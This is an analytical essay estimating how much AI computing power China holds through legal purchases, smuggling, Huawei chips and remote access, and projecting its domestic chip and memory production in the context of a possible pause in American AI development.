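According to *Global Compute and National Security* (Egan, 2025), the United States began controlling exports of chipmaking equipment to China in 2019 but did not restrict AI chips until October 2022. It then banned exports of Nvidia's A100, released in 2020, and of any equally capable chip. By then, Chinese buyers had about 198,000 A100s, equivalent in computing power to about 62,000 H100s.

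Nvidia responded to each new US export limit with a chip designed to fall just under it. The A800 and H800 kept almost all the arithmetic speed of the A100 and H100 but had slower links to other chips. Chinese companies bought about 120,000 of each before the US government banned sales of both in October 2023. Nvidia then introduced the H20, which has about 15% of the arithmetic speed of the contemporary H200 but can move data in and out of memory very quickly. It sold China about 1.5 million H20s before the US government stopped the sales in April 2025.

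The 1.5 million H20s add only 224,000 H100-equivalents to the count because the conversion is based on arithmetic speed. The H20 is arguably better than the H100 at running a finished model, so the total for legally sold chips, about 460,000 H100-equivalents including some AMD chips, understates how much AI China can serve to users. That total is still the most reliable number in the count because the sellers are public companies that report their revenue.

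The H200 could change that total substantially. On December 8, 2025, the Trump administration announced that it would allow sales to China. One H200 counts as roughly one H100-equivalent and has more than six times the processing power of an H20. McGuire (2025), in *China's AI Chip Deficit*, considers a case in which Nvidia ships China three million H200s in 2026, which would more than double ChinaTalk's figure for all of China's computing power. ChinaTalk left H200s out because the orders were still unconfirmed, and the number that have arrived since then is the biggest unknown in the legal total. The chips would certainly be useful, since IFP notes that, as of December 2025, 18 of the world's 20 most powerful publicly documented clusters mainly used chips from the H100 and H200 generation.

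### Smuggled chips

ChinaTalk estimates that smugglers brought 140,000 H100-equivalents into China in 2024 and 312,000 in 2025. The 2025 figure comes from a simulation that picks a random value for each uncertain input from a plausible range, calculates the total, and repeats this 200,000 times. News that Supermicro executives had plotted to sell China $2.6 billion worth of Nvidia chips raised the 2025 estimate by 30%, from 240,000.

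Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026) gives a higher median estimate of 660,000 through 2025, with a range from 290,000 to 1.6 million. The low end is fairly solid, because indictments and investigative reporting alone account for nearly 300,000. Everything above that is an estimate of undetected smuggling.

Trade statistics are another source of evidence. According to Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI*, China recorded $3.8 billion of server imports from Malaysia in 2024 and 2025, but Malaysia recorded only $0.6 billion of server exports to China. Such mismatches often have innocent causes, and many servers contain no AI chips. In *No Red Flags*, Nanos, Patel and Sherman (2026) therefore look at prices for signs of AI chips. The servers in the Malaysian and Indonesian data cost $350,000 to $450,000 each on average, far too much for ordinary machines.

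SemiAnalysis says more than 1.5 gigawatts of restricted Nvidia chips have ended up in China. At about 1.5 kilowatts per H100, that is enough power to run a million H100s, and newer chips do more work per watt. If SemiAnalysis is right, ChinaTalk's estimate of 452,000 is much too low, or smuggling grew enormously in 2026, or both.

### Huawei's chips and the dies from Taiwan

Chinese-designed chips add about 904,000 H100-equivalents, of which Huawei's Ascend 910B and 910C supply 701,000. Alibaba, Baidu, Cambricon and other designers account for the rest.

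Many of Huawei's chips were designed in China but use dies (the pieces of silicon that do the computing) made by the Taiwanese manufacturer TSMC. TSMC made nearly three million of these dies in 2023 and 2024 for Huawei, which had ordered them through a front company in breach of American rules. RAND estimates that they are equivalent to about a million H100s. Adding that million to ChinaTalk's figure would double-count dies that are already inside the finished chips. A 910B contains one die and a 910C two, so the 600,000 910Bs and 650,000 910Cs that ChinaTalk counts would have used 1.9 million dies, all of which TSMC could have supplied. McGuire also suspects that Chinese factories made few or none of these chips.

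By that calculation, Huawei could have had up to a million TSMC dies left over, equivalent to perhaps 350,000 H100s. Each die must be packaged with high-bandwidth memory (HBM) before it can be used for AI. The US restricted HBM exports to China in December 2024, and a shortage of HBM limited Huawei's output of finished chips in 2025.

Huawei's chips also perform below their specifications in practice. ChinaTalk counts a 910C as 77% of an H100, but McGuire reports that DeepSeek's researchers measured 60%. Using the 60% figure would lower the total by about 110,000 H100-equivalents.

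### Chips used from abroad

The computing power that Chinese companies use remotely is the largest item and the least certain. ChinaTalk estimates it at 1.03 million H100-equivalents, with a range from 600,000 to 1.8 million. Much of it is in Southeast Asia, where the biggest project is a cluster that Oracle and ByteDance, the owner of TikTok, have in Johor, Malaysia. The American cloud companies would not tell ChinaTalk how much of their capacity serves Chinese customers.

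These overseas chips seem useful for large training runs, although ChinaTalk doubts it because of the delay in sending data between China and a distant data centre. During training, the chips mostly exchange data with one another inside the building, and engineers can start a run and collect the result from anywhere. The White House says Moonshot trained Kimi K3 on banned American chips in Thailand, as McGuire told the Council on Foreign Relations. If so, China's best model of last summer was trained on this part of the stock.

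Until last month, remote access to chips looked set to grow fast. In October, ServerNews' *Китай обходит санкции США через облака* (2026) reported a forecast that it would rise from 1 million H100-equivalents in 2026 to 2.8 million by the end of 2027.

On November 19, 2026, the United States began requiring a licence to supply advanced chips to any data centre, anywhere in the world, if the supplier knows the data centre will provide "significant" computing power to companies with headquarters in China. BIS (2026), the Commerce Department bureau that runs export controls, says the aim is to bring remote access into line with the limits on physical shipments. The threshold for "significant" is 12 million units of "total processing performance", according to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026). An H100 has about 15,800 units, so a Chinese customer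 can rent roughly 760 H100s at one site, or across linked sites, before the rule applies. Data centres that already serve Chinese companies above the threshold have 90 days, until February 17, 2027, to get a licence or "face future export restrictions".

The same rule requires licences for chips going to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Brazil and Thailand, with an exception for American companies. It also formally scraps most of the Biden administration's AI Diffusion Rule of January 2025, which would have capped chip exports to most countries. The Trump administration never enforced the Diffusion Rule.

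| Source of computing power | H100-equivalents | 90% range | Position in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Legal purchases | 460,000 | 395,000 to 570,000 | H200 sales possible under licence, not in the count |
| Smuggled | 452,000 | 194,000 to 1.35 million | Illegal, with tighter checks in Southeast Asia |
| Chinese designs, including TSMC dies | 904,000 | 560,000 to 1.1 million | TSMC route closed, Chinese production continuing |
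| Remote access | 1.03 million | 600,000 to 1.8 million | Licence required above about 760 H100s |
| Total | 2.8 million | 1.8 to 4.8 million | |

### How far to trust the total

The second part of ChinaTalk's *How Much Compute Does China Have?* works backwards from the compute needed to train and serve China's models, and also arrives at about 2.8 million. This agreement adds only limited confidence because the result depends on the share of China's chips running at any given moment. ChinaTalk assumes 20%, within a range of 10% to 30%. At 10% the estimate would be about 5.6 million, and at 30% about 1.9 million.

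An official figure is perhaps a better check. A reader of the first ChinaTalk article pointed to a Chinese government speech that put the country's AI computing power at 1,590,000 petaflops at the end of 2025. A petaflop is 10^15 operations a second, about the peak speed of one H100, so that would be 1.6 million H100-equivalents. ChinaTalk's three sources inside China add up to 1.8 million, which is close if the official counted operations in the same number format.

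A count from the end of 2025 also goes out of date quickly. Emberson reports in *Global AI computing capacity is doubling every 7 months* that the world's stock of AI computing power has grown about 3.3-fold a year since 2022. ChinaTalk's count of 2.8 million was about 14% of a world total of 20 million. If China had added nothing in 2026 and the rest of the world had kept growing at that rate, China's share would now be around 5%.

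### Why the national ratios disagree

Published estimates of America's compute lead range between about five to one and nine to one. AI Futures Project's *Why America Wins* gives the United States 75% of the world's advanced AI chips in 2024 and China 15%, or five to one. RAND's 2025 chart shows 77% and 12%, or 6.4 to one, although this is rounded up to "roughly 10 times" in the text. Rhodium Group's *Recursive Self-Denial* (2026) projects a gap of about six to one for 2027 unless enforcement tightens, and Parrack uses nine to one.

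Most of that spread could come from whether a chip that a Chinese company rents in Malaysia is counted as China's. Phillips-Robins, Tawil and Winter-Levy (2026), in *The Compute Coalition*, say the United States hosted around 75% of the world's high-performance AI computing power in 2025. That is 15 million of the world total of 20 million H100-equivalents, or 8.3 times the 1.8 million inside China and 5.4 times the full 2.8 million that Chinese companies can use. During a pause, the first ratio applies if the United States has shut off remote access, and the second applies if it has not.

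Chinese sources give a much smaller gap. Li (2026), in *China’s share of global computing capacity likely to reach 30% by 2030*, reports an academician's figures of 46% for the United States and 21% for China, just over two to one. These are shares of "computing capacity", which presumably includes ordinary servers as well as AI chips, so they are weak evidence of who can train a frontier model.

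### What one training run needs

A national total has to cover every company and every use, but matching the leader's best model takes only one successful training run, which needs far fewer chips than most discussions of the compute lead suggest. A run of 10^26 operations would occupy 100,000 H100s for about 29 days. Spread over three months, it would need about 32,000 H100s, just over 1% of ChinaTalk's estimate of what China can use. If an Ascend 910C delivers 60% of an H100's performance, as DeepSeek reports, the same run would take about 53,000 of them.

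In December 2026, Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, wrote in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* that most of the Claude models released that year, including some that advanced the frontier, had used fewer than 10^26 operations. He added that outsiders had usually guessed too high. So the example, if anything, overstates the number of chips needed for much of the 2026 frontier.

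If American developers paused now, China would only have to match models that already exist. It would not need the millions of chips that CSIS expects a single frontier training run to require by 2030 if current trends continue, a number China might well struggle to find. A shortage of chips for the final training run is therefore a weak reason to expect a long catch-up time.

The shortage is more serious for the work surrounding the final run. Developers also need chips to test ideas in smaller runs, many of which fail, to generate and grade practice tasks with models, and to serve customers. Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI has about 1.7 million H100-equivalents, so a 32,000-chip run would occupy about 2% of them for three months, and OpenAI evidently has uses for the rest. DeepSeek had no trouble completing a competitive final run, but it has said repeatedly, most recently in the paper on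 its V3.2 model, that access to computing power is its biggest constraint.

How much this scarcity would slow China's own research depends on how many chips a single developer could obtain, and a government could change that number by decree.

### Pooling chips in a national project

China's chips are spread over many companies, as America's are. *Why America Wins* estimated that DeepSeek had barely 1% of the world's advanced AI computing power, while Google had about 15% and OpenAI 5 to 10%. In the scenario it describes, China has 15% of the world total, starts to concentrate its chips in 2026, and puts 10% of the world total into one national project. The leading American project has 15 to 20%. America's advantage is then five to one between the countries, but only 1.5 or two to one between their leading projects.

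More recent counts give similar results. Pooling two thirds of the 1.8 million H100-equivalents inside China would yield 1.2 million, about 70% of what Epoch AI attributes to OpenAI. If a leading Chinese developer has 3.5 times less than OpenAI, as Parrack's ratio implies, it now has around 490,000, and pooling would give it about two and a half times as many. No plausible amount of smuggling would increase a single developer's supply by as much within a year.

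Pooling China's chips for a single large training run would be slow and expensive. The chips are of many kinds, and software written for Nvidia's has to be adapted to run on Huawei's. The chips also need to be close together on very fast links, so connecting data centres in different provinces would not be enough. China's plan for 2026 to 2030 includes a national network to link scattered computing facilities, but it would help more with experiments, which can run separately, than with the final run. Nvidia will not service smuggled chips. Most of the chips are also already in use, and if the government took two thirds of them, Alibaba and ByteDance would have to turn customers away.

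The AI Futures Project had pooling begin in 2026 and nearly finish in 2027, a pace it considered generous to China. Nothing in the November data centre evidence suggests that China is ahead of that pace. A pause might give Beijing a motive to pool its chips, because it would know it had limited time to catch up. But a six-month pause could easily end before most of the chips were pooled. The first 50,000 or 100,000 would be far easier to assemble, and would be enough for a final run.

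### Data centres and electricity

China can power installed chips more easily than the United States can. McGuire, who thinks China is badly short of chips, accepts that it equals or surpasses America in electricity generation. At 1.5 kilowatts per H100-equivalent, the whole stock inside China would draw about 2.7 gigawatts. Even three times that would be less than 0.3% of the country's generating capacity, which exceeds 3,000 gigawatts.

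China lacks the chips to fill its data centres. Cottier and Bye (2026), in *What Huawei’s Horinger data center reveals about China’s compute gap*, used satellite images to study a Huawei campus in Inner Mongolia that is among the largest AI data centres in the country. Its AI servers can draw up to 286 megawatts, but it has only about 7% of the computing power of Colossus 2, SpaceX's data centre in Tennessee. Cottier and Bye expect it to remain far behind until at least 2028.

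Even so, Horinger is big enough for the example. A run on 32,000 H100s would draw about 48 megawatts. If Huawei's chips needed three times as much power for the work, the same run would draw 144 megawatts, about half of what the site can supply.

American developers, by contrast, can buy the best chips, but grid capacity, permits and local opposition delay the construction of data centres. Phillips-Robins and colleagues estimate that a large data centre in the United States takes about 24 months from approval to running chips, and that a one-year delay costs its owner more than a doubling of electricity prices would. China's advantage in electricity supply would therefore matter much more in a pause lasting several years, since its factories might by then be making enough chips to use it.

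### What would change once a pause began

The leader could not take back chips already in China, but it could cut off those that Chinese companies use abroad. These make up more than a third of ChinaTalk's total, so cutting them off would matter about as much as any other input to the catch-up time. Rhodium Group estimates that robust enforcement against remote access and smuggling, together with an end to H200 licences, would double America's lead in 2027 from 6:1 to 12:1. Under a more transactional approach, where Chinese companies rent openly from American cloud providers, the lead would peak at 7:1.

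A pause would not necessarily bring tighter chip controls, but a government that had just stopped its own developers would have strong reason to impose them. Some tightening has already happened. Nvidia has reportedly told its manufacturing partners to halt shipments of AI servers to four Southeast Asian countries, and Nanos and colleagues report that data centre operators with Chinese tenants are trying to sell their chips. They also note that Chinese companies are still allowed to build data centres in the United States and use them from abroad, which leaves a large gap in the controls.

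Smuggling is harder to predict. Stricter checks would reduce the supply, but China would want the chips more, and every operator who lost a Chinese tenant would have used chips to offload. A pause might also free up chips. If American developers trained fewer models and did not use the spare capacity to serve customers, chips would get cheaper and Nvidia would look harder for other buyers. Parrack's kind of slowdown, in which companies keep deploying AI at full scale, would probably avoid that surplus.

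Huawei is unlikely to get another windfall like the TSMC dies. If the United States also closed the other foreign routes, nearly all growth in China's computing power would have to come from its own factories. Huawei, the largest Chinese chip designer, is on course to produce about 1/25 as much computing power as Nvidia (Somala and Bye, 2026, *How far behind Nvidia is Huawei?*).

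## Projecting the holdout's own chip production

A leading AI chip needs logic dies to do the arithmetic and high-bandwidth memory (HBM) to supply them with data. Chinese companies can make both, but for now they have far more trouble making HBM.

### From wafer to finished chip

A logic die begins on a round silicon wafer 300 millimetres across. A lithography machine projects a circuit pattern onto the wafer with light, other machines etch the pattern and deposit new layers, and the cycle repeats many times. The finest patterns need extreme ultraviolet (EUV) light. Only ASML, a Dutch company, has ever manufactured EUV machines, and export controls keep them out of China. SMIC, China's leading chip manufacturer, uses older deep ultraviolet (DUV) machines and builds up each fine pattern from several coarser exposures. The extra exposures cost money, slow production and create more chances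 for defects on every wafer.

SMIC's best process in mass production fits 113 million transistors into a square millimetre, while the TSMC process for Nvidia's new Rubin chips fits 224 million. The industry calls SMIC's process "7 nm-class", a generation name rather than a measurement. Epoch AI expects SMIC to remain at 5 to 7 nm until at least the end of the decade.

Some dies on every wafer have defects, and the yield is the share that work. If defects fall evenly across the wafer, then

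yield = e^(−defects per square centimetre × die area in square centimetres)

Large dies therefore fail much more often. In Epoch AI's example, if 70% of 137-square-millimetre Huawei phone chips worked, the same defect density would leave only 12% of 800-square-millimetre dies working. By the same formula, the yield would be 18% for a die of 665 square millimetres and 35% for one of 400.

Those last two sizes are roughly the dies in Huawei's AI chips. The Ascend 910C, its best chip of 2025, has two dies of about 665 square millimetres, and the new Ascend 950 has two of about 400. A wafer has room for around 80 of the larger dies or 143 of the smaller. At the yields above, one wafer would produce seven 910Cs or 25 Ascend 950s. A 910C has 77% of the arithmetic speed of an H100 on paper and a 950 has only half, but the wafer of 950s would still provide more than twice as much computing power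 as the wafer of 910Cs. McGuire takes Huawei's move to a weaker chip as a sign that SMIC is struggling. That may well be right, but the move was also a sensible way to get more computing power from each wafer when yields are low.

HBM consists of memory dies stacked eight or twelve high and connected through the silicon. CXMT is China's largest memory maker, and a smaller company, XMC, is also starting to make HBM. Packaging then joins the logic dies and memory stacks on a shared base. A failure at this stage wastes good logic dies and memory. Epoch AI assumes that 80% of Huawei's packages work.

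JP Morgan estimates that SMIC needs about eight months to turn a blank wafer into a packaged Ascend chip, while TSMC needs about three for a similar process (Tom's Hardware, *Huawei expects 12 billion in AI chip revenue this year*).

### The calculation for 2026 and 2027

Whichever part is scarcer limits the number of finished chips:

finished chips = packaging yield × the smaller of (good dies / dies per chip) and (memory stacks / stacks per chip)

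Multiplying the number of chips by the performance of one chip gives the total computing power. The example here is the Ascend 950DT, the version of the 950 that needs HBM. Each chip takes two logic dies and four memory stacks.

For the logic dies, *Huawei Ascend Production Ramp* (Patel, Kourabi et al., 2025) conservatively estimates SMIC's capacity at 7 nm and below as 45,000 wafers a month by the end of 2025 and 60,000 by the end of 2026. Because of the eight-month delay, the first figure is a fair guide to chips finished in 2026 and the second to chips finished in 2027. Suppose Huawei's AI chips get a quarter of those wafers, which is below the maximum of 20,000 a month in the paper's baseline.

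Epoch AI uses estimates that CXMT was starting 5,000 wafers of high-bandwidth memory (HBM) a month at the end of 2025 and will start 30,000 a month by the end of 2026 and 55,000 by the end of 2027. It assumes that a wafer takes five months to become part of a finished chip, that Huawei gets 75% of CXMT's HBM in 2026 and 70% in 2027, and that XMC supplies Huawei with a further amount equal to 10% of CXMT's output. If CXMT's production grows steadily between those dates, Huawei gets about 84,000 HBM wafers for chips finished in 2026 and 308,000 for chips finished in 2027.

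CXMT's weak point is its yield, the share of chips that work. *CXMT to start AI memory production* (Popa, 2026) cites a Reuters report that puts the yield for its HBM3E chips at only 20% to 30%, against about 70% at SK Hynix, the South Korean market leader. CXMT's first HBM is less advanced than HBM3E, so this figure is only a rough guide to its yield. If a memory die measures about 120 square millimetres, a wafer has room for 520 dies, enough for 65 stacks of eight. At a 25% yield, the wafer would produce about 16 stacks.

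| | 2026 | 2027 |
|---|---|---|
| SMIC wafers for Ascend | 135,000 | 180,000 |
| Good logic dies, at 50 a wafer | 6.8 million | 9 million |
| Chips the logic dies would allow | 3.4 million | 4.5 million |
| HBM wafers for Huawei | 84,000 | 308,000 |
| Memory stacks, at 16 a wafer | 1.3 million | 4.9 million |
| Chips the memory would allow | 0.34 million | 1.2 million |
| Finished chips, at 80% packaging yield | 270,000 | 990,000 |
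| H100-equivalents, at 0.5 a chip | 130,000 | 490,000 |

Memory limits chip production in both years. The supply of logic dies would be enough for ten times as many chips as the memory supply allows in 2026, and nearly four times as many in 2027. Even if CXMT matched SK Hynix's 70% yield next year, memory would still run out before logic dies. Epoch AI's more detailed model gives 240,000 chips for 2026, close to the 270,000 estimated here.

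Both results for 2026 may be too high, because CXMT appears to be behind the schedule they assume. The Information's *China's CXMT Makes Breakthrough in Advanced Memory Chips* reported that CXMT had begun making HBM3E in small quantities by late August. In October, CXMT planned to start volume production within two months. Downing (2026) wrote in *China's memory giants have a record year as Huawei ships HBM* on November 25 that no Chinese maker was producing HBM in volume yet. Memory made this winter will go into chips finished well into 2027.

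### How Huawei got past the shortage in 2026

Epoch AI nevertheless estimates that Huawei will make about 1.5 million AI chips this year, six times what Chinese HBM alone would allow. It breaks the total down by where the memory comes from. Counting each 950 as half an H100 and each 910C as 77% of one gives the last column:

| Chip | Memory | Number in 2026 | H100-equivalents |
|---|---|---|---|
| 950PR | Slower non-HBM memory, probably from CXMT | 750,000 | 380,000 |
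| 910C | Foreign HBM, stockpiled or smuggled | 430,000 | 330,000 |
| 950DT | Chinese HBM | 240,000 | 120,000 |
| 950DT | HBM smuggled in 2026 | 80,000 | 40,000 |

The total, 870,000, is close to Epoch AI's figure of 880,000. Nearly half of it comes from the 950PR, which Huawei designed to work without real HBM. Huawei describes the chip's memory as its own HBM, and Downing notes that the company ships it without naming a source. The 950PR has as much memory as the 910C but half the memory bandwidth. Huawei intends it for the part of inference where a model processes the user's input, which takes a lot of arithmetic and relatively little memory traffic. The chip would be less useful for generating answers, and long practice runs during training involve a lot of generation.

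Huawei cannot sustain production of the 910C because the chip relies on stockpiled foreign HBM. Chinese companies stockpiled some 13 million stacks in late 2024, before American controls took effect, and Epoch AI expects the stockpile to run out this year. If Huawei made another 750,000 950PRs in 2027, plus the 990,000 chips from the calculation above, it would produce about 870,000 H100-equivalents, the same as this year. A fourfold increase in output from Chinese HBM would therefore do little more than make up for the loss of foreign memory.

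### Whether wafers could be the limit instead

SMIC's wafers are scarce too. In *China's AI chip race leaves 15 chipmakers chasing SMIC's 7nm capacity*, Liang and Li (2026) call its limited capacity a more immediate constraint on replacing Nvidia than China's ability to design chips. James (2026) reports in *SMIC posts record $3B quarter and hikes wafer prices* that SMIC was already running at 93.7% of capacity last spring and raising its prices. Another Chinese designer, Cambricon, hopes to make 500,000 AI chips this year. According to Tom's Hardware's *Cambricon targets 500,000 AI chips in 2026*, SMIC could give Cambricon more wafers only by taking them from other important customers, such as Huawei and the makers of phone chips.

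For this year's output, though, Huawei does not seem to need many wafers. About 1.07 million finished 950s require 2.7 million good dies. If 35% of dies work, each wafer yields about 50 good ones, so Huawei would need 4,500 wafers a month, or a tenth of SMIC's advanced capacity. If only 10% worked, it would need over a third of that capacity. Wafers could be a tighter limit than memory if SMIC's yields are very low, and nobody outside SMIC knows whether they are. However, according to Patel and colleagues, China asked Washington in 2025 trade talks to relax the controls on HBM and did not ask for more access to TSMC or to lithography machines, which suggests that memory is the tighter limit.

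The bottleneck could also shift from HBM to logic production. A chip that needs less memory per unit of computing power needs more logic, so working around the HBM shortage increases the demand on SMIC.

### Competing forecasts for Huawei

Anthropic's *2028* (2026) cites an analysis by McGuire in which Huawei produces 4% as much computing power as Nvidia in 2026 and 2% in 2027. Those percentages come from McGuire's most generous case for Huawei, in which he doubled his median assumptions to show that his conclusion would still hold. In the median case, Huawei produces under 3% as much as Nvidia in 2026 and 1% in 2027. Anthropic does not mention that it is citing the high case, even though the high case weakens its argument that China is far behind.

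| Forecast | Huawei's AI chips | Nvidia's AI chips | Huawei's output as a share of Nvidia's |
|---|---|---|---|
| McGuire, median case | 1 million in 2026, 2 million in 2027 | 6.75 million, then 10.1 million | Under 3%, then 1% |
| McGuire, high case | 2 million in 2026, 4 million in 2027 | Same | 4%, then 2% |
| Epoch AI, all memory sources | 1.5 million in 2026 | 5.9 million | Just under 4% |
| Epoch AI, Chinese HBM only | 240,000 in 2026 | 5.9 million | About 0.5% in 2026, 1% in 2028 |
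| Patel and colleagues, Chinese HBM only | 250,000 to 300,000 in 2026 | None given | None given |

McGuire's high case for Huawei's output as a share of Nvidia's has turned out about right for 2026, because both companies are making fewer chips than it assumed. Its 2% for 2027 is also plausible, although Huawei looks unlikely to make anywhere near 4 million Ascends that year. Epoch AI expects Nvidia's output to grow from 23 million H100-equivalents in 2026 to nearly 100 million in 2028. At a constant growth rate, Nvidia would make just under 50 million in 2027, and Huawei's 870,000 would be a little under 2% of that.

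Past forecasts of Huawei's chip production have tended to be too low. In June 2025, the US Commerce Department said China would make 200,000 AI chips that year, but Epoch AI now estimates that Huawei alone made 800,000. Patel and colleagues were roughly right about how little HBM China would make in 2026. But they also expected Huawei to make fewer than a million chips without more foreign HBM. They dismissed slower memory as unsuitable for leading models, but Huawei used it for half its output. Forecasts based on one bottleneck can miss ways around it, so the figures for 2027 are more likely to be too low than too high.

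Epoch AI's *Why China isn't about to leap ahead of the West on compute* describes the software for Chinese chips as bug-prone and poorly documented. When DeepSeek tried to train its R2 model on Huawei's Ascend chips, it could not complete a training run even with help from Huawei engineers, and it went back to Nvidia. Huawei's share of useful computing power is therefore presumably smaller than its nominal share, at least for training.

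### The case for faster growth

Optimists about Chinese chipmaking expect the memory shortage to pass quickly. Futurum's *Escape Velocity* describes the HBM gap as "one cycle, not one decade". SK Hynix shipped HBM3E in volume in 2024. Futurum expects CXMT to ship equivalents in 2026 and says it plans to follow with HBM4, the next generation, in 2027. The 2026 date already looks a year too early, because Tom's Hardware's *CXMT reportedly begins risk production of HBM3E memory* suggests mass production in 2027. That would put CXMT about three years behind SK Hynix, still far less than a decade.

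Huawei will launch the Ascend 960DT in the first quarter of 2027 and the 960PR in the third, according to AsiaOne's *China's Huawei sets 2027 launch for new AI chips* (2026). *China's chip push gains momentum* (Ma, 2026), in the Chinese state newspaper Global Times, says the 960DT is three quarters ahead of its original date. Each generation should double the performance of the last. With a fixed supply of HBM, this would double Huawei's total output of computing power only if the new chip needed no more memory than the old one. If it needed twice as much, total output would not change. Ma also mentions that CXMT has begun mass production of a new generation of ordinary memory. If Epoch AI is right about what goes into the 950PR, that memory may raise Huawei's output next year more than HBM3E will.

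Ma (2026), in *SMIC's Q3 net profit more than doubles as domestic chip substitution accelerates*, reports that SMIC had record quarterly revenue of $3.19 billion and quotes an industry analyst who thinks the manufacturing gap with the international frontier "is no longer wide". The revenue is poor evidence for that, because SMIC's co-chief executive attributed the growth to power-management chips, specialty memory and controllers, none of which needs a 7 nm process. He also expects a severe industry-wide shortage of chipmaking capacity in 2027, lasting until at least mid-2028.

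The Global Times also points to a new lithography machine from Shanghai Micro Electronics Equipment, China's main maker of such machines. The company says its machines have processed more than 10 million wafers on Chinese production lines. But the new model is a dry machine, which has air between the lens and the wafer, and fine 7 nm patterns need an immersion machine, which has water there instead. Chinese dry machines could increase the volume of chips more than their quality, by taking over the coarser layers and freeing imported machines for the fine ones.

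A Chinese-made EUV machine would matter far more. CSIS relayed reports that Huawei was testing a prototype and aimed to use it to make 5 nm chips by 2026 and reach volume production by 2027. Huawei's published plans do not fit that timetable. Epoch AI expects the 2027 chips to use the same SMIC process as this year's, and the 2028 chip to use one only 20% denser. CSIS warns that China might hide a breakthrough for a year or two, so a lack of news is weaker evidence against one than it would be elsewhere.

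Huawei is also trying to do without EUV by stacking logic dies, a technique it calls LogicFolding. TrendForce reports that this year's stacked phone chip has 53.5% more transistors per square millimetre than last year's, and that the first AI chip to use the technique will be the Ascend 990 in about 2030. Phone chips are much easier to stack. At the defect rate in the earlier example, about half of stacks of two phone dies would work, but only about 1% of stacks of two 800-square-millimetre dies would.

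### What equipment controls can still do

SMIC and CXMT have expanded largely with foreign machines. Patel and colleagues describe several gaps in the export controls. The US often exempts Japanese and Dutch suppliers from new rules and expects their governments to pass matching ones, which arrive six months late or never. Chinese buyers use the delay to order years' worth of equipment. ASML could still legally sell the NXT:1980, a machine that can make 7 nm chips, to China, even to some of SMIC's sites. CXMT could get Japanese tools for making the vertical connections in HBM. Huawei is building its own factories and spent $7.3 billion on chipmaking equipment in 2024. Patel and colleagues cite reports that those factories could together outproduce SMIC.

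Anthropic wants the United States to close the gaps in its export controls on DUV machines and their servicing. CXMT and SMIC already own the machines that will make next year's chips, so a ban on new sales would mainly reduce output from about 2028 on. A ban on servicing could start to reduce output within months, because lithography machines need regular maintenance and spare parts. It would also give Chinese companies a strong reason to learn to service the machines themselves.

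Existing limits do seem to constrain memory makers. Hess (2026), in *CXMT to start HBM3E production despite low yields amid tight domestic market*, links CXMT's decision to produce HBM3E at such low yields to a memory shortage in China and restrictions on importing critical equipment. According to Epoch AI, export controls still don't cover most of the tools for bonding one die on top of another, which partly explains why Huawei has committed to stacking.

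### Why output can rise while the share falls

In McGuire's high case, Huawei makes twice as many chips in 2027 as in 2026, but the computing power it produces halves as a share of Nvidia's. The average Ascend chip gets weaker as the 950 replaces the 910C, so Huawei's total computing power grows by only about 60%. Nvidia's roughly triples, because it makes 50% more chips and each is about twice as powerful. TSMC's newest process alone is heading for 100,000 wafers a month, according to TechNode's *TSMC's 2nm monthly capacity to reach 100,000 wafers* (2026). SMIC's entire advanced capacity is forecast to reach 80,000 wafers a month by the end of 2027.

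More Chinese memory will not be enough to reverse this. Epoch AI estimates that Nvidia has 73 times as much usable high-bandwidth memory (HBM) as Chinese suppliers can give Huawei in 2026, but only 11 times as much in 2028. Over the same two years, Nvidia's advantage in computing power per gigabyte of memory grows from about three times to nine. Even if Huawei smuggled in ten times as much HBM as its domestic suppliers provide in 2028, it would produce only about 11% as much computing power as Nvidia. Huawei does better on memory bandwidth, the rate at which chips can read and write data. Its share of bandwidth rises from 1.4% to 3.2% on Chinese HBM alone. Serving models to users depends heavily on bandwidth, so China's position there would improve somewhat.

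These shares all assume that American companies keep buying chips. A pause in model development would not by itself stop them, since they could use new chips to serve customers, and America's compute lead would keep growing. If the pause also stopped chip purchases, the American stock would stop growing and every chip China added would lower the ratio of American to Chinese compute.

Suppose the purchases stopped today. The United States had about 15 million H100-equivalents at the end of 2025, and at the usual rate of growth it would now have about 50 million. China would have about 4 million, counting last year's stock and Huawei's output this year. Let Huawei add a million in each of the next two years. For 2030, Epoch AI has an optimistic scenario in which China starts 18 times as many HBM wafers as at the end of 2026, and Huawei makes 12 to 18 million H100-equivalents. Taking 4 million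 for 2029 and 15 million for both 2030 and 2031 gives:

| Purchases stop for | American stock | Chinese stock | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| No time | 50 million | 4 million | 12.5 to 1 |
| 1 year | 50 million | 5 million | 10 to 1 |
| 5 years | 50 million | 40 million | 1.25 to 1 |

The last row depends on a scenario at the favourable end for China, and it leaves out Chinese designers other than Huawei and the wearing out of old chips on both sides. But it shows how differently the two kinds of pause would affect the compute lead. A milder rule, under which American companies kept buying at a fixed annual rate, would preserve most of the lead. If Nvidia's production stopped growing in 2028, the company would still make about seven times as much computing power in 2030 as Huawei does in the optimistic scenario.

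If purchases stopped, South Korean memory makers would also have a lot of HBM and no American buyers for it. Epoch AI calls the tenfold smuggling case implausible because it would involve more than $40 billion of memory, but it would be less implausible if those makers had lost their usual customers.

### When China could supply itself

The AI Futures Project thinks China may be able to make significant numbers of its own chips in the early 2030s if the United States keeps enforcing its export controls as poorly as it has. Strict enforcement that also covered key equipment and components could delay independence until the late 2030s. The project separately says that China is not on track to make the whole supply chain domestic before 2030, and that strong enforcement could delay this until between 2035 and 2040.

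The forecast dates from 2025, but little has happened since then to justify changing it. SMIC still uses DUV, domestic HBM has progressed more slowly than hoped, and in Epoch AI's optimistic scenario Chinese output takes off only around 2030. Huawei would then be making 12 to 18 million H100-equivalents, more than half of what Nvidia makes today. Li (2026), *China chip profits jump 18.5-fold on AI demand*, includes an industry forecast that China will meet 66% of its own needs for advanced chips by 2035, which falls between the two dates.

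China could be independent in this sense without matching Nvidia, but it would need to make enough chips, without foreign parts, to keep training and serving competitive models after the United States had closed every other route to compute.

Chinese factories could do little to change the outcome of a one-year pause. If Beijing placed an order with SMIC on the first day, the finished chips would not arrive until the ninth month, and a new factory would not open in time. China would still add the roughly one million H100-equivalents it was already going to make. American export policy could easily matter more. Three million H200s, the number in McGuire's example, would give China more computing power in a year than he expects it to be able to make domestically until 2028 or 2029.

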